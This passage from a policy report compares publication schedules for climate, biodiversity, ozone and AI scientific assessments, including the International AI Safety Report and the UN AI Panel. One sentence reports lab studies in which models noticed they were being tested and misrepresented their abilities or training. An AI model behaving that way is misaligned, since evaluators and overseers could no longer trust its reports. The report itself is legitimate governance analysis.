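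One way to test the complaint about speed is to compare the time authors would have with the time they had in the previous cycle. The bureau chose the seventh assessment's authors in August 2025, so option 1 gives Working Group III 37 months. The group had 47 months in the sixth cycle and would have 47 again under option 3, but the sixth cycle's original timetable allowed it only 39, before the pandemic caused delays. Compared with that original timetable, option 1 gives Working Group I three months less and Working Group II seven months less. Authors also have more to read now. The co-chairs' schedule looks demanding, especially for Working Group II, but not reckless.

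Governments also need time to review the reports. Under option 1, three long reports arrive in five months, and a small ministry would have to comment on overlapping drafts. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) reports that Zambia proposed keeping the review periods apart and giving developing countries more support, while still finishing before the summit. That seems a better answer to the stated problem than a later date alone, though it wouldn't satisfy a government that wanted to keep the reports away from the summit.

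Even the fast options would only partly serve the stocktake. According to Bomzan, its technical phase, in which experts examine the evidence, ends in June 2028. Only the Working Group I report would be out by then. The other reports would reach ministers just before the political phase.

The meeting in Addis Ababa also ended without a budget. The IPCC depends on voluntary contributions, and its biggest funder, the United States, left in January 2026. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) describes an open letter about the money and the timetable from scientists working on the reports. In early December governments met again online and agreed on a budget for 2027, so the work can continue. They put off the decision on dates until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027, according to *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp* (Øvrebø, 2026).

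Skea had warned that publication by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. Either that deadline was flexible or governments have already given up on publishing in 2028. The scientists in charge still recommend 2028, and the authors are still drafting without knowing their deadline.

### Calls for shorter reports, and the replies

Researchers have questioned the long cycle since at least 2008. That year the IPCC's chair reported suggestions from scientists that seemed to favour a set of focused special reports over another comprehensive assessment, according to *A New Assessment Cycle*. Livingston collects later proposals, which include splitting the assessment into several, writing shorter reports on particular topics and regions, and evaluating climate policies after the fact. In a 2010 debate in *Nature*, the climate scientist John Christy went further and wanted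 a continuously revised text, like Wikipedia.

Continuous revision has become technically easier. In one of the futures that Buck and colleagues sketch, AI agents continuously screen the literature and update draft chapters, and human authors check their work. But Buck and colleagues argue that half of the IPCC's job is getting scientists and governments to agree on the summary, and that software that speeds up its production might undermine that agreement. Governments would also have no fixed text to approve if it changed every week.

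Another reply is that a series of short reports can easily demand more work from the people who produce them than one long report, because each needs its own outline, author team and review. Governments seem to have taken this view, since IPCC member states had a chance to move towards shorter, more focused products and mostly kept the comprehensive assessment. The IPCC produced three special reports in its sixth cycle and plans one in the seventh, on climate change and cities, although it is also preparing two methodology reports and updating a set of technical guidelines.

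### What fills the gaps

The IPCC uses special reports to answer questions between full assessments. Its special report on 1.5°C of warming took just under three years from request to publication, which is quick by IPCC standards. Special reports can't be much quicker because they go through scoping, drafting, two reviews and approval, like the main reports.

Annual updates come from outside the IPCC. Since 2023, climate scientists led by Piers Forster have published *Indicators of Global Climate Change*, which recalculates headline numbers each year with methods close to those of the sixth assessment. One is the remaining carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit with an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. Working Group I put it at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020, and the 2025 edition of *Indicators* put it at 130 billion from the start of 2025.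 Emissions in those five years account for only about 200 billion tonnes of the difference, and most of the rest reflects revised estimates. A government that had simply subtracted each year's emissions from the IPCC's figure would have arrived at a budget more than twice the newer estimate.

The UN Environment Programme's annual *Emissions Gap Report* compares projected emissions with the levels needed to meet the temperature goals. It tracks policy, which can change faster than the climate. According to bianet's *Holding climate science hostage* (2026), an opinion article by a long-standing IPCC contributor, the 2026 edition projected 2.6°C of warming this century if countries fully carry out their current pledges, up from 2.3–2.5°C a year earlier. The article attributes the increase to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to revised estimates of past emissions. A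 ministry relying on the 2022 mitigation report would not have had this information.

Some indicators are published even faster. On 12 October, the EU's Copernicus service reported that the global temperature in September 2026 was 1.63°C above the pre-industrial level, according to Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse over when the next big climate warning*.

These products can be fast because they update known quantities with settled methods, largely taken from the slower assessments, and don't require government approval. Governments have still spent almost three years fighting over the IPCC's dates while all of these updates were freely available. Apparently they don't regard a current number as a substitute for a text they have all accepted.

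### IPBES: one subject at a time

Biodiversity has a similar body, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which governments set up in 2012 partly on the IPCC's model. It differs from the IPCC mainly in carrying out separate assessments on subjects that its member governments choose and help scope. Each assessment has its own authors, two rounds of review and a summary that governments approve. Subjects so far include pollinators (2016), land degradation (2018) and invasive species (2023).

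This lets IPBES fit the effort to the subject. Its fast-track assessment of pollinators took about two years, while 145 authors from 50 countries worked for three years on the 2019 global assessment. A dispute about one report also need not delay the others, whereas the IPCC's three working group reports and its synthesis report are linked.

A body can publish often and still rarely return to the same subject. IPBES has published a major report in most years since 2018, but its second global assessment is due only in 2028, nine years after the first, so the interval *I* for any one subject remains long. An AI body that covered jobs one year, cyberattacks the next and children's safety the year after would have the same problem. Its chapter on cyberattacks would go badly out of date even though it published a report every year.

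### The Montreal Protocol: different clocks for different questions

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits countries to phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 6 requires the parties to assess their control measures at least every four years, starting in 1990, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. Expert panels supply that information beforehand.

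Three panels carry out the ozone assessments. The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the state of the ozone layer and the atmosphere, the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers the consequences for health and ecosystems, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel covers possible replacements for the controlled chemicals and their cost. Each panel writes a full assessment every four years. The technology panel also reports every year, with help from specialist committees on subjects such as refrigeration, foams and fire protection.

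The parties meet annually and can put questions to the panels through formal decisions. Some of this work is routine, such as reviewing exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Countries can apply for an exemption if they say they have no alternative for a particular crop. A committee under the technology panel examines each application and recommends an amount, and the parties decide. A four-year assessment cycle would be too slow for this, because growers need an answer before the season starts.

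Other questions arise unexpectedly. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. The parties asked the scientific and technology panels to investigate. A task force of the technology panel reported on possible sources in 2019, and the scientific panel delivered its full report in 2021. The parties got both reports without waiting for the next four-year assessment or creating a new body.

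The treaty also lets the parties tighten the phase-out schedule for a chemical already on its list by an "adjustment", which binds all of them without a new round of national ratifications. This makes fast reports useful, because governments can act within a year or two if the technology panel reports that a substitute has become cheap.

The ozone panels are the closest precedent for assessing AI because they follow a technology as well as a natural system. Atmospheric chemistry changes slowly enough for a report every four years. The price and performance of refrigerants change too quickly for that, and the parties arranged for an annual report on them and a way to ask questions between reports. Evidence about AI also changes at different speeds. Findings on its effect on jobs barely changed in nine months, while benchmark scores became obsolete in the same period.

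The ozone panels have an easier task than an AI panel would. They follow a limited list of chemicals, and a new refrigerant takes years to develop, test and install. Many of the technology panel's specialists work in the industries concerned, which gives the panel practical knowledge but also obvious conflicts of interest. Some of their employers could also profit from phasing out a chemical by selling its replacement. An AI developer has less to gain from a finding that its product is dangerous, so an AI panel should expect less help from industry.

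### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Long cycles suit subjects whose findings stay valid for about as long as the wait for the next report. In AI, this may be true of findings on how people learn, how firms reorganise and whether a regulation works, but it isn't true of findings on capabilities. The last Working Group I cycle took about eight years. A time horizon that doubled every seven months over that period would end up about 12,000 times the published figure, even before counting the time taken to produce the report. The trend is unlikely to hold steady for that long, but the figure would still need updating sooner.

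Annual indicators need a stable measure, which AI mostly lacks. Forster's group can update the carbon budget because climate scientists agree on what they are measuring and keep long records. AI researchers repeatedly have to revise or replace their tests. Anyone producing an annual AI update therefore has to explain each time whether its figures are comparable with the previous year's, which Forster's group needs to do far less often.

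The UN Panel had far more applicants than places, so wide authorship is possible in principle. But its 40 members had about four months to write their first report, while the IPCC's 700 authors had years. More contributors from outside the membership could widen the expertise but would require more coordination before each deadline.

AI also has no counterpart to the decisions that the climate and ozone reports inform. The Montreal parties can ask precise questions because they have binding obligations to meet, and climate negotiators have a scheduled stocktake. The UN Panel reports to a Dialogue that does not regulate, and it chooses its own subjects for thematic briefs. Until governments have decisions that depend on the Panel's findings, they will find it hard to say which findings they need every year and which can wait.

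The UN Panel's schedule is better protected from delay than the IPCC's because Resolution 79/325 already requires an annual report. The Panel doesn't need 195 governments to agree on each publication date, so a few states can't hold up an edition as they have held up the seventh climate assessment. Those states could still try to change the interval when the General Assembly reviews the Panel's terms.

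## Annual assessments of AI

The Safety Report and the UN Panel together published four reports between May 2024 and July 2026. They are only roughly annual, since the gaps between editions of the Safety Report were eight months and then 13. Their contributor lists, cut-off dates and contents pages give some idea of how much a team can do in about a year.

### Three editions of the Safety Report

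Governments commissioned the Safety Report at Bletchley in November 2023, and an interim version was presented at the Seoul summit six months later. In a closing note to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, Bengio (2024) said that the short time had left many important issues unaddressed or only briefly covered. He had taken no input from companies, to avoid conflicts of interest, and had consulted very few civil society groups. For the next edition, he wanted to cover more of the literature and be more explicit about how convincing particular studies were.

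| Edition | Named writers, including leaders | All contributing experts | Pages before the references | Summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 17 | 75 | 90 | Seoul, May 2024 |
| First, January 2025 | 30 | 96 | 229 | Paris, February 2025 |
| Second, February 2026 | 33 | over 100 | 156 | New Delhi, February 2026 |

The first full edition involved much wider consultation, with 19 civil society organisations and 14 companies reviewing it. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and the UK government published the report the following month. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique of the report, puts its length at nearly 300 pages and objects that it deals mainly with technical ways of reducing risk. The second edition added a section on how society can absorb and recover from harm, though not necessarily in response to the critique.

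Planning for the second International AI Safety Report began in February 2025, a month after the first appeared, and lasted until July. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on evidence published before December 2025, which left about four months between the end of planning and the cut-off. The writers sent early drafts to outside specialists, then sent a combined draft to the government-nominated advisers, about 30 civil society organisations, a group of senior researchers and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The report came out on 3 February 2026, according to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), and governments met in New Delhi later that month.

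Both full editions of the Safety Report appeared within about two months of their cut-off dates, while the IPCC's last physical science report took six months. Two months leave little time for outside review, so many of the reviewers presumably read drafts that lacked the latest evidence.

### The two Key Updates

The team published its first Key Update in October 2025, between the two full editions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that AI was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", and that significant changes could happen within months and sometimes weeks.

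The first update covered new capabilities and what they meant for biological risks, cybersecurity, jobs and human oversight of AI. It described a few laboratory studies in which models detected that researchers were testing them and gave misleading answers about their abilities or training.

The second update, on 25 November, covered safeguards and risk management. *Second key update* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists its main findings: twelve companies had published safety frameworks that year, but outsiders could hardly verify whether they kept to them; safeguards against misuse had improved but still failed against sophisticated attacks. In AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), Bengio said the aim was to give decision-makers timely updates before the next full edition.

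The publication dates didn't serve that aim very well. Readers waited more than eight months for the first update, then received two updates and a full report within 16 weeks. The second edition opens with a page of seven key developments since the first, at least six of which had already appeared in some form in the Key Updates. Governments that read the updates therefore had most of the main news two to four months early. An update in the summer of 2025 would have shortened the wait, but the team was still planning the next edition then.

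The updates also drew on the same people. Of the first update's 18 writers, 16 also wrote the second edition and the other two were consultants to it. The advisers nominated by 30 governments had three documents to comment on in quick succession. The October update lists five outside researchers who commented on it, far fewer than reviewed the full report, and this lighter checking is part of why a short report can be quick.

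When the Australian department revised its page on the Key Updates in June 2026, it still counted only two. Bengio's team does not appear to have announced a third since then, or a date for a 2027 edition, so governments can't yet treat Key Updates as a regular series. This may be because Bengio now has the UN Panel's work as well, or because the Panel's own reports have made another update less necessary.

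### The UN Panel's first report

The UN Panel's members took office in February 2026, first met in early March and published their Preliminary Report on 1 July. According to the United Nations' software-generated transcript of the launch, Ressa said the members wrote the report in "about a month and a half". She also said its figures ran through May, which already felt like a while ago in this field. By that account, the figures were only about a month old at publication. Bengio said the collaboration had been surprisingly effective given how little time they had, and Guterres called the report a "down payment".

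Ressa also said that forty scientists who have to agree move towards the centre, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She described the result as the minimum that everyone accepts, and said that even this was alarming enough. Governments can probably rely more on a finding that every member accepted, but six weeks is a short time to negotiate. Members may have run out of time and left out some contested findings whose evidence would have stood up to a longer discussion. Readers can't tell how often this happened.

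The gaps the Panel acknowledges have other causes. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI. It also judged the evidence on AI's macroeconomic effects and environmental footprint too uneven for firm conclusions, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. A few more months of writing would not have helped much with either subject. Bengio said at the launch that studies of jobs take a year or two, and Ressa said that nobody can compare figures for AI's energy and water use because they are not reported to a common standard.

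The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls its first report "preliminary" because it marks the start of the work. The Panel plans to gather more evidence through consultations and contact with other scientists before its next annual report, due in May 2027, ten months after the first. If the production lag stays the same, the members will have until about April 2027 to hold the consultations and take in new evidence.

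Translation may also need more time. The Panel's website has the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French. Delegations that work in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish therefore have the summary without the evidence behind it. To publish the full text in every language on the same day, the Panel would have to finish writing earlier.

### What a fixed date buys

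A ministry that knows when a report is due can set aside staff to read it and prepare a position for the meeting that follows. The report also reaches ministers while they are paying attention to the subject. IISD (2026) reports that in Geneva, the Panel presented its findings and Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as the priorities.

However, these meetings decide little, so the benefit is smaller than it would be at a climate negotiation. Before the New Delhi summit, Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect treaties, though he thought such events helped countries to coordinate informally (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). Timing an assessment for a February summit also does not help a government that is drafting its own AI law in October.

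A yearly report also lets readers follow a question over time. Both full editions of the Safety Report cover what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. The second says that AI agents can reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year before. Governments can compare that figure with the next edition's if both use the same measure and standard of reliability.

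On some subjects, the reports hardly form a series. The interim report gave AI's effects on the environment two pages at most, and the first full edition gave them 11. The second edition dropped the subject, along with bias, privacy and copyright, to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems and leave broader concerns to bodies such as the UN Panel. That division of labour was sensible, but anyone who wants to know how the evidence on AI's energy use has changed since 2024 now has to compare texts by different authors, written under different rules.

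The contributor lists give only weak support for another supposed benefit of a regular date, that it keeps an experienced team together. All 17 writers of the interim report stayed for the first full edition, eight months later. Only 13 of that edition's 30 writers returned for the second, which had 33 writers, and the first edition's two leaders moved into advisory roles. Four of the original 17 have written all three reports. The secretariat kept five of its ten people between the two full editions.

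Some turnover is useful because new writers may notice mistakes that the old ones had stopped seeing. But new writers also need time to learn the process, and a yearly schedule leaves little time for that. The UN Panel may keep more of its members because they serve for three years, although they too could resign.

### What it costs

A fixed cut-off can fall just before an important release. Writing of the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. It scored well above any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. One of the results was a breakthrough that Bengio says he had thought was out of reach until recently.

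He added a two-page note at the front of the report, saying that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. The note kept the report from looking out of date when it came out, but its evidence was the newest in the report and also the least checked. It relied on early results from the company that had built o3, and no public information was yet available on how o3 did on more open-ended work.

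This was not especially bad luck. Suppose important releases come at random, on average once every *M* months, and the production lag is *L* months. The chance that at least one falls between the cut-off and publication is

1 − e^(−*L*/*M*)

If an important release comes every three months on average, which is only an assumption, a two-month lag between the evidence cutoff and publication gives a 49% chance that the assessment will miss at least one. Cutting the lag to one month reduces the chance to 28%. Publishing in a different month makes no difference unless developers release their models on a predictable schedule.

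Government decisions can also make a report out of date. At the UN Panel's launch, an Al Jazeera reporter said that the US government had withdrawn two AI models, Mythos and Fable 5, and had reinstated them the night before. Ressa replied that the Panel had included a box on Mythos, so its readers had some background.

When a report is tied to a meeting, the meeting's host also sets the interval between reports. The Safety Report had nine months between the Seoul and Paris summits and twelve between Paris and New Delhi. The UN Panel has ten months before its next Dialogue. Authors can't easily delay a report for another month of review once ministers have arranged to attend the meeting, so a short interval probably means less checking.

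Some of the work of writing and reviewing a new edition goes into text that has hardly changed. The explanation of how developers build general-purpose AI takes up seven pages in the first full edition and nine in the second. The second edition adds some new material, mainly on techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. But the basic account of neural networks is much the same, and a diagram from the first edition is reused with small changes.

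Most of the Safety Report's writers are researchers at universities, institutes and charities, who fit this work around other duties. Bengio is a professor with roles at two research organisations, and he also leads both assessments. On a yearly schedule, the writers have to start planning the next edition almost as soon as they finish the last. This burden may partly explain the high turnover between the full editions, although the contributor lists don't give reasons for leaving.

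### Ways to lighten the work

A body could keep a standing text and mark what has changed. Authors would revise the explanation of neural networks only when it needed correcting, and reviewers would concentrate on the new passages. The Safety Report does this in part. Its second edition has a page of key developments, and each section includes what has changed since the first edition, but the team still reissues the whole text. The UN Panel has published only one annual report, so it had no earlier text to compare it with. It could start marking changes in May 2027.

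In a standing text, authors may not recheck old paragraphs against new evidence. They could date each section to show when someone last checked it, so that readers can tell whether an unchanged conclusion has been reviewed or neglected.

Rotating the subjects would save more work. An annual report could update capabilities every year and return to jobs or education every second or third year, when new studies are more likely to have come out. Neither body rotates subjects in its main report. The Safety Report dropped several subjects altogether, and the UN Panel covered all seven of its domains in its first report. The Key Updates come closest because they focus on subjects that had changed a great deal, though the first update also returned to jobs, where little had changed.

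Permanent staff could keep the evidence up to date between editions. The second edition of the Safety Report lists 14 people in its secretariat, nine at the UK's AI Security Institute and five at Mila. AAP's press release describes the institute's role as operational support, and the writers are a separate group. A few full-time scientific editors could log new studies as they come out, so each edition would start with a sorted collection of evidence. Some governments might object if those editors worked for the UK, in which case the report would need a more neutral employer or its own budget. The UN Panel could use similar help, since its members have other jobs and must write a full report every year.

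### Two annual reports with one chair

The two reports overlap less than they might have, because the Safety Report has narrowed its scope and only the UN Panel covers the benefits of AI in any depth. But both still assess capabilities, cyberattacks, the labour market and the danger that people could lose control of AI systems. This duplication takes up the time of the relatively few experts who can do this work for governments.

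The overlap would be worthwhile if each body checked the other's conclusions, but their close ties limit how far they can. Both reports present governments with the same central problem, that evidence about AI's risks arrives slowly while the technology moves fast. The Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma". The UN Panel's press release says that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That may well be right, but the agreement may be partly due to the shared chair. Both bodies also have ties to Mila, which supplies part of the Safety Report's secretariat and says that several members of its community contributed to the UN Panel's report.

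Both are still worth reading. Bengio is one of 40 members of the UN Panel but has ultimate responsibility for the Safety Report. If the Safety Report makes a strong claim and the Panel leaves it out, the Panel may have failed to agree on it or lacked the time to discuss it. A government could ask the co-chairs which it was.

The two bodies would check each other better if different people led the chapters that overlap. Each could also record its conclusions on a few shared questions, such as how fast capabilities are growing, before seeing the other's draft. Governments could then give more weight to agreement between the bodies than they can now, although the writers would still have read many of the same papers.

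Governments also gain if the reports come out at different times of year. In 2026 they received the Safety Report in February and the UN Panel's report, with newer benchmark scores, five months later. The two reports have the same chair, which should make their dates easier to coordinate. But if the Safety Report came out in February again in 2027, the Panel's report would follow in May, and governments would wait about nine months for the next full assessment. Publishing the Safety Report in November instead would space the two evenly, but would mean no longer timing it for the summits.

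## Assessments every two years, and slow and fast reports side by side

An AI body that published a full report every two years could fit in much of the outside review that a yearly timetable leaves no time for. No one seems to have published a proposal for one. Diplomats negotiating the UN Panel in 2025 changed how it would choose its members but kept the annual report. The May draft, which the civil society project CADE summarised in *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, combined an annual report with a 20-member appointment committee, which had been dropped by August.

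### What a second year would buy

The biodiversity panel put its pollinator assessment through two rounds of review within two years, whereas the UN Panel's members wrote their first report in about six weeks.

A longer interval would also be easier on the experts who write the reports. In the Oxford proposal, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) doubted that a single committee could staff several working groups, write their reports and produce a comprehensive report in one year. They also thought the workload might drive some experts to leave after a short time.

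The slow pace of research is a weaker reason for assessments every two years than it seems. If studies of jobs take a year or two, as Bengio says, each two-yearly edition should have new results to report. But a study published just after the cut-off would wait two years for the next edition. A yearly report could include it sooner, and the chapter on jobs could stay unchanged in years without new evidence.

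With a two-year interval, governments with few AI experts would have half as many reports to read and drafts to comment on. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and many presumably have no specialist of their own. They wouldn't have longer to read each report, though, because that depends on the gap between publication and the meeting, which was five days in 2026.

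### The UN calendar

The Dialogue meets every year, so a report every two years would leave every second meeting without a new one. The Panel's members serve for only three years, until February 2029. The table shows which Dialogues would get a new report, assuming the 2029 meeting falls after the current members have left.

| Dialogue | Annual report | Two-yearly from 2026 | Two-yearly from 2027 |
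|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026, Geneva | Yes | Yes | No |
| May 2027, New York | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2028, Geneva | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reports presented by the present members | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A two-yearly series that began in 2026 would have no report for the 2027 Dialogue, where governments may need one most. The UN General Assembly's resolution requires the Co-Chairs of that Dialogue to hold consultations between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These understandings will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact, at which states may also decide the Panel's future. Governments would enter both discussions with only the preliminary report of 2026. Later editions would also keep coming out in years when the Dialogue meets in Geneva.

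Starting in 2027 would avoid that problem, but the current members would finish only one report. They would do much of the work on the 2029 edition and leave before presenting it.

### Two-yearly reports on fish and climate

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) reports on the world's fish stocks and fish farms every two years. It followed *The State of World Fisheries and Aquaculture 2024* (2024) with a new edition, on schedule, in June 2026. According to DevelopmentAid's *SOFIA 2026* (2026), the new edition puts production in 2024 at a record 235 million tonnes. The production data were therefore almost 18 months old at the launch, and they will be about three and a half years old if the next edition appears in June 2028.

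Reports published every two years can still be hard to compare. The share of sustainably fished stocks fell from 64.5% to 62.4% between FAO reports, according to the certification body MSC (2026). But the FAO had adopted a new method that covers more stocks, which may explain some of the change.

In Australia, the national science agency CSIRO and the Bureau of Meteorology publish *State of the Climate* every two years. CSIRO's *Report at a Glance* summarises the eighth edition, which has data up to 2023. The next edition was due in 2026, but it is unclear whether it appeared on time. Between editions, the bureau publishes an annual record of the country's weather and climate, which complements the two-yearly report, according to its *Annual Climate Statement 2025*. The 2025 statement came out on 9 February 2026, after a preliminary summary in January (Bureau of Meteorology, 2026). Readers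 can therefore see last year's temperature within weeks, while scientists have two years to explain the long-term trends.

It is unclear why either organisation chose two years, but the interval suits the Australian figures. CSIRO puts the country's warming since 1910 at 1.51 ± 0.23°C, which averages about 0.013°C a year. Even if the current rate were three times the average, two more years would add about 0.08°C, well within the uncertainty. AI time horizons grow far too fast for the same interval. Even if they doubled only every seven months, a published figure would be too low by a factor of 14 just before the next edition.

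Under the Paris Agreement, countries also have to report every two years on their emissions and climate policies. Each government writes its own transparency report, so these reports offer little evidence of how long a scientific panel needs. They are more relevant to the burden on governments. The rules let the least developed countries and small island states report at their own discretion, which suggests that negotiators thought even a two-year interval would be too demanding for some.

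### A slow report and a fast one

A report every two years is a compromise between careful checking and recent evidence. The alternative is to produce a slow report and a fast one. The ozone treaty's panels already do this, with full assessments every four years and a technology report every year. In August 2024, authors from the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Oxford and other institutions proposed something similar for AI, but with a separate organisation for each report.

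*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), which drew on an expert workshop held that July, argued that no single process could be fast, broad, rigorous and politically accepted. A report that covers only the risks of advanced AI may frustrate countries that worry more about missing the benefits. Ireland's representative had already called the interim Safety Report's tone "excessively negative" in a published dissent. A broader report would take longer and give governments more to disagree about, and countries such as the UK and the US might object that it diluted the discussion of risk.

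There is a similar conflict over who writes the text. Governments are more likely to accept findings that they helped to draft, but their involvement slows the work and can weaken the result. Pouget and colleagues mention accusations that the IPCC made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. They therefore divided the work as follows:

- **A broad UN report:** scientists and governments would write it together over several years, much as the IPCC does. It would cover the benefits of AI as well as its risks. Pouget and colleagues valued the negotiation itself, because the officials involved would go on to work on AI in other forums.
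- **A narrow report on advanced AI:** independent academics would publish it at least once a year and control the text. Governments might endorse the list of questions but would have little other input. The authors could then discuss forecasts and scenarios, which governments would be more likely to fight over.

The narrow report would continue the work of the Safety Report, but with a permanent host, long-term funding and a lasting mandate. Pouget and colleagues rated three possible hosts, using "robust" to mean that a host could keep working through political or commercial disputes among its members and funders.

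| Host | Competent | Independent | Robust | Globally inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced AI. They had the technical knowledge, but only ten countries and the EU had committed to setting one up, fewer than had backed the Safety Report at Bletchley. The OECD had long experience with yearly expert reports, but its 38 members are mostly rich countries and do not include China. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific organisations, was the most independent of the three but often depended on funding for individual projects. Pouget and colleagues called the ratings initial indications and did not choose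 among the three.

They wanted the two reports to be loosely linked. The UN could sign a memorandum formally requesting the annual report for use in its own work. The two organisations could also admit each other as observers, hold joint events or share some experts and staff. But if the annual report had to wait for a UN decision, a dispute at the UN could delay it. The UN would also need other sources on advanced AI, because some states might reject a report that relied on a process they felt excluded from.

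A report's quality may matter more than its formal links. Pouget and colleagues give the example of the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change that the UK government commissioned. The UN drew on it without any formal arrangement.

### What the UN adopted instead

The General Assembly gave the Panel the slow report's broad scope, but the fast report's annual interval and independent authors. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientist-led UN process might dilute the content on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. They also wrote that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable. The Panel is fairly close to that fallback.

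So far there is little sign of dilution. The Panel's brief of September 2026 dealt with loss of control, one of the risks that Pouget and colleagues feared a broad UN report would neglect. The Panel's legitimacy is harder to judge. States adopted the resolution by consensus and most sent delegations to Geneva, but no government has had to agree to any particular finding.

The slow report also looks less attractive than it did in 2024. Pouget and colleagues already saw growing politicisation at the IPCC, and its member governments have since failed repeatedly to agree on dates for their next assessment. An AI report on the same model could have stalled before drafting began. Still, governments may feel more bound by a text they have negotiated, and neither AI body now produces one.

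The other half of the proposal is only partly in place. The Safety Report has continued under the UK's temporary secretariat, as Pouget and colleagues recommended for the period before a permanent host took over. Resolution 79/325 doesn't mention the report. Bengio is the main link between the two bodies, and no memorandum sets out their separate roles.

Governments therefore have two fast reports but no slow one. The lack of a slow report may matter most for jobs, education and the effects of regulation, where evidence takes years to build up and conditions differ most between countries.

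### Working groups that report twice a year

Morse and colleagues proposed that a single body, the UN Panel, do both the fast and the slow work. It would have four working groups, covering capabilities and risks, AI's impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development. Each group would publish a report and then an update six months later, and could also publish ad hoc reports on urgent subjects. A separate expert committee would start drafting the annual report from the groups' first reports, add material from the updates, and publish in time for the Dialogue.

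For a Dialogue in May, the groups might publish in October and update in April. The committee would have about six months to draft, but the April evidence would arrive only weeks before the meeting. During those weeks, advisory councils from industry and civil society might still be commenting, and a council of 40 states would have to approve the text. The committee would have to either include the newest findings with little checking or leave them out. Leaving them out might be acceptable, since anyone who needed the latest capability figures could read the update.

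Four groups reporting twice a year, plus the annual report, would make nine publications before any ad hoc ones. Morse and colleagues planned for 15 to 20 experts in each group and the same number on the committee, a total of 75 to 100 people. The UN Panel has 40 members, and the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources", with voluntary contributions on top. The Panel therefore seems unable to produce nine publications a year.

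Morse and colleagues also proposed that each working group have an organisation as vice-chair, to preserve experience when individual experts left. For the group on capabilities and risks, they suggested the UK's AI Security Institute, which helps to run the Safety Report. That would have formally linked the two assessments, which now have no such link, and made them easier to merge.

The Panel could adopt a smaller version under its present mandate. The resolution lets it set up working groups, so a capabilities group could publish a short thematic brief before each of the Co-Chairs' updates to the General Assembly. This would give governments figures about every six months without requiring eight working-group reports.

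The annual report could then vary in depth. The United Nations (2026) describes the 2027 edition as the Panel's first comprehensive report, due about 14 months after the members' first meeting. The resolution requires a "summary report" every year but doesn't require each one to examine every subject equally closely. A comprehensive report every second year, with a shorter one in between, would give the chapters on jobs and education most of the benefits of a two-year interval while still providing a report for every Dialogue.

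However, strictly alternating short and comprehensive reports would clash with members' three-year terms. After 2027, the next comprehensive report would be due in 2029, when new members might have been in office for only a few months. It would be better to publish a short report in the first year of each term, as in 2026, and a comprehensive one in the second. In the third year, members could return to the subjects where the evidence had changed most.

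## Assessments triggered by events

In September 2026, the UN Panel issued a thematic brief on the July security breach at Hugging Face, 70 days after the attack ended. That is fast for an international body. If the Panel published only once a year, governments would have waited until May 2027 for its view. But the Panel had no published rule for choosing this event and no right to see the evidence, and it will probably need both to issue briefs regularly.

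### What a body has to settle in advance

An event-driven assessment has six parts. The table shows how the Panel handled each one in its first brief.

| Part | Question to settle | The Panel's first brief |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which events justify an assessment? | No fixed trigger |
| Right to invoke it | Who can start the work? | The Panel, when it thinks a brief is necessary |
| Access to facts | Who must supply evidence, and by when? | Nobody; the Panel used published material |
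| Short review | Who checks the draft? | No published procedure for briefs |
| Publication | When does it appear, and with what status? | Online, as an "advance unedited version" |
| Link to the next full report | Who corrects the findings or carries them over? | Updated versions promised; annual report due in May 2027 |

In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promised thematic briefs on "developments as they arise", without saying what counts as a development. This leaves the Panel free to act quickly, since no government has to agree first, but governments can't predict whether the next serious incident will lead to a brief.

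### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

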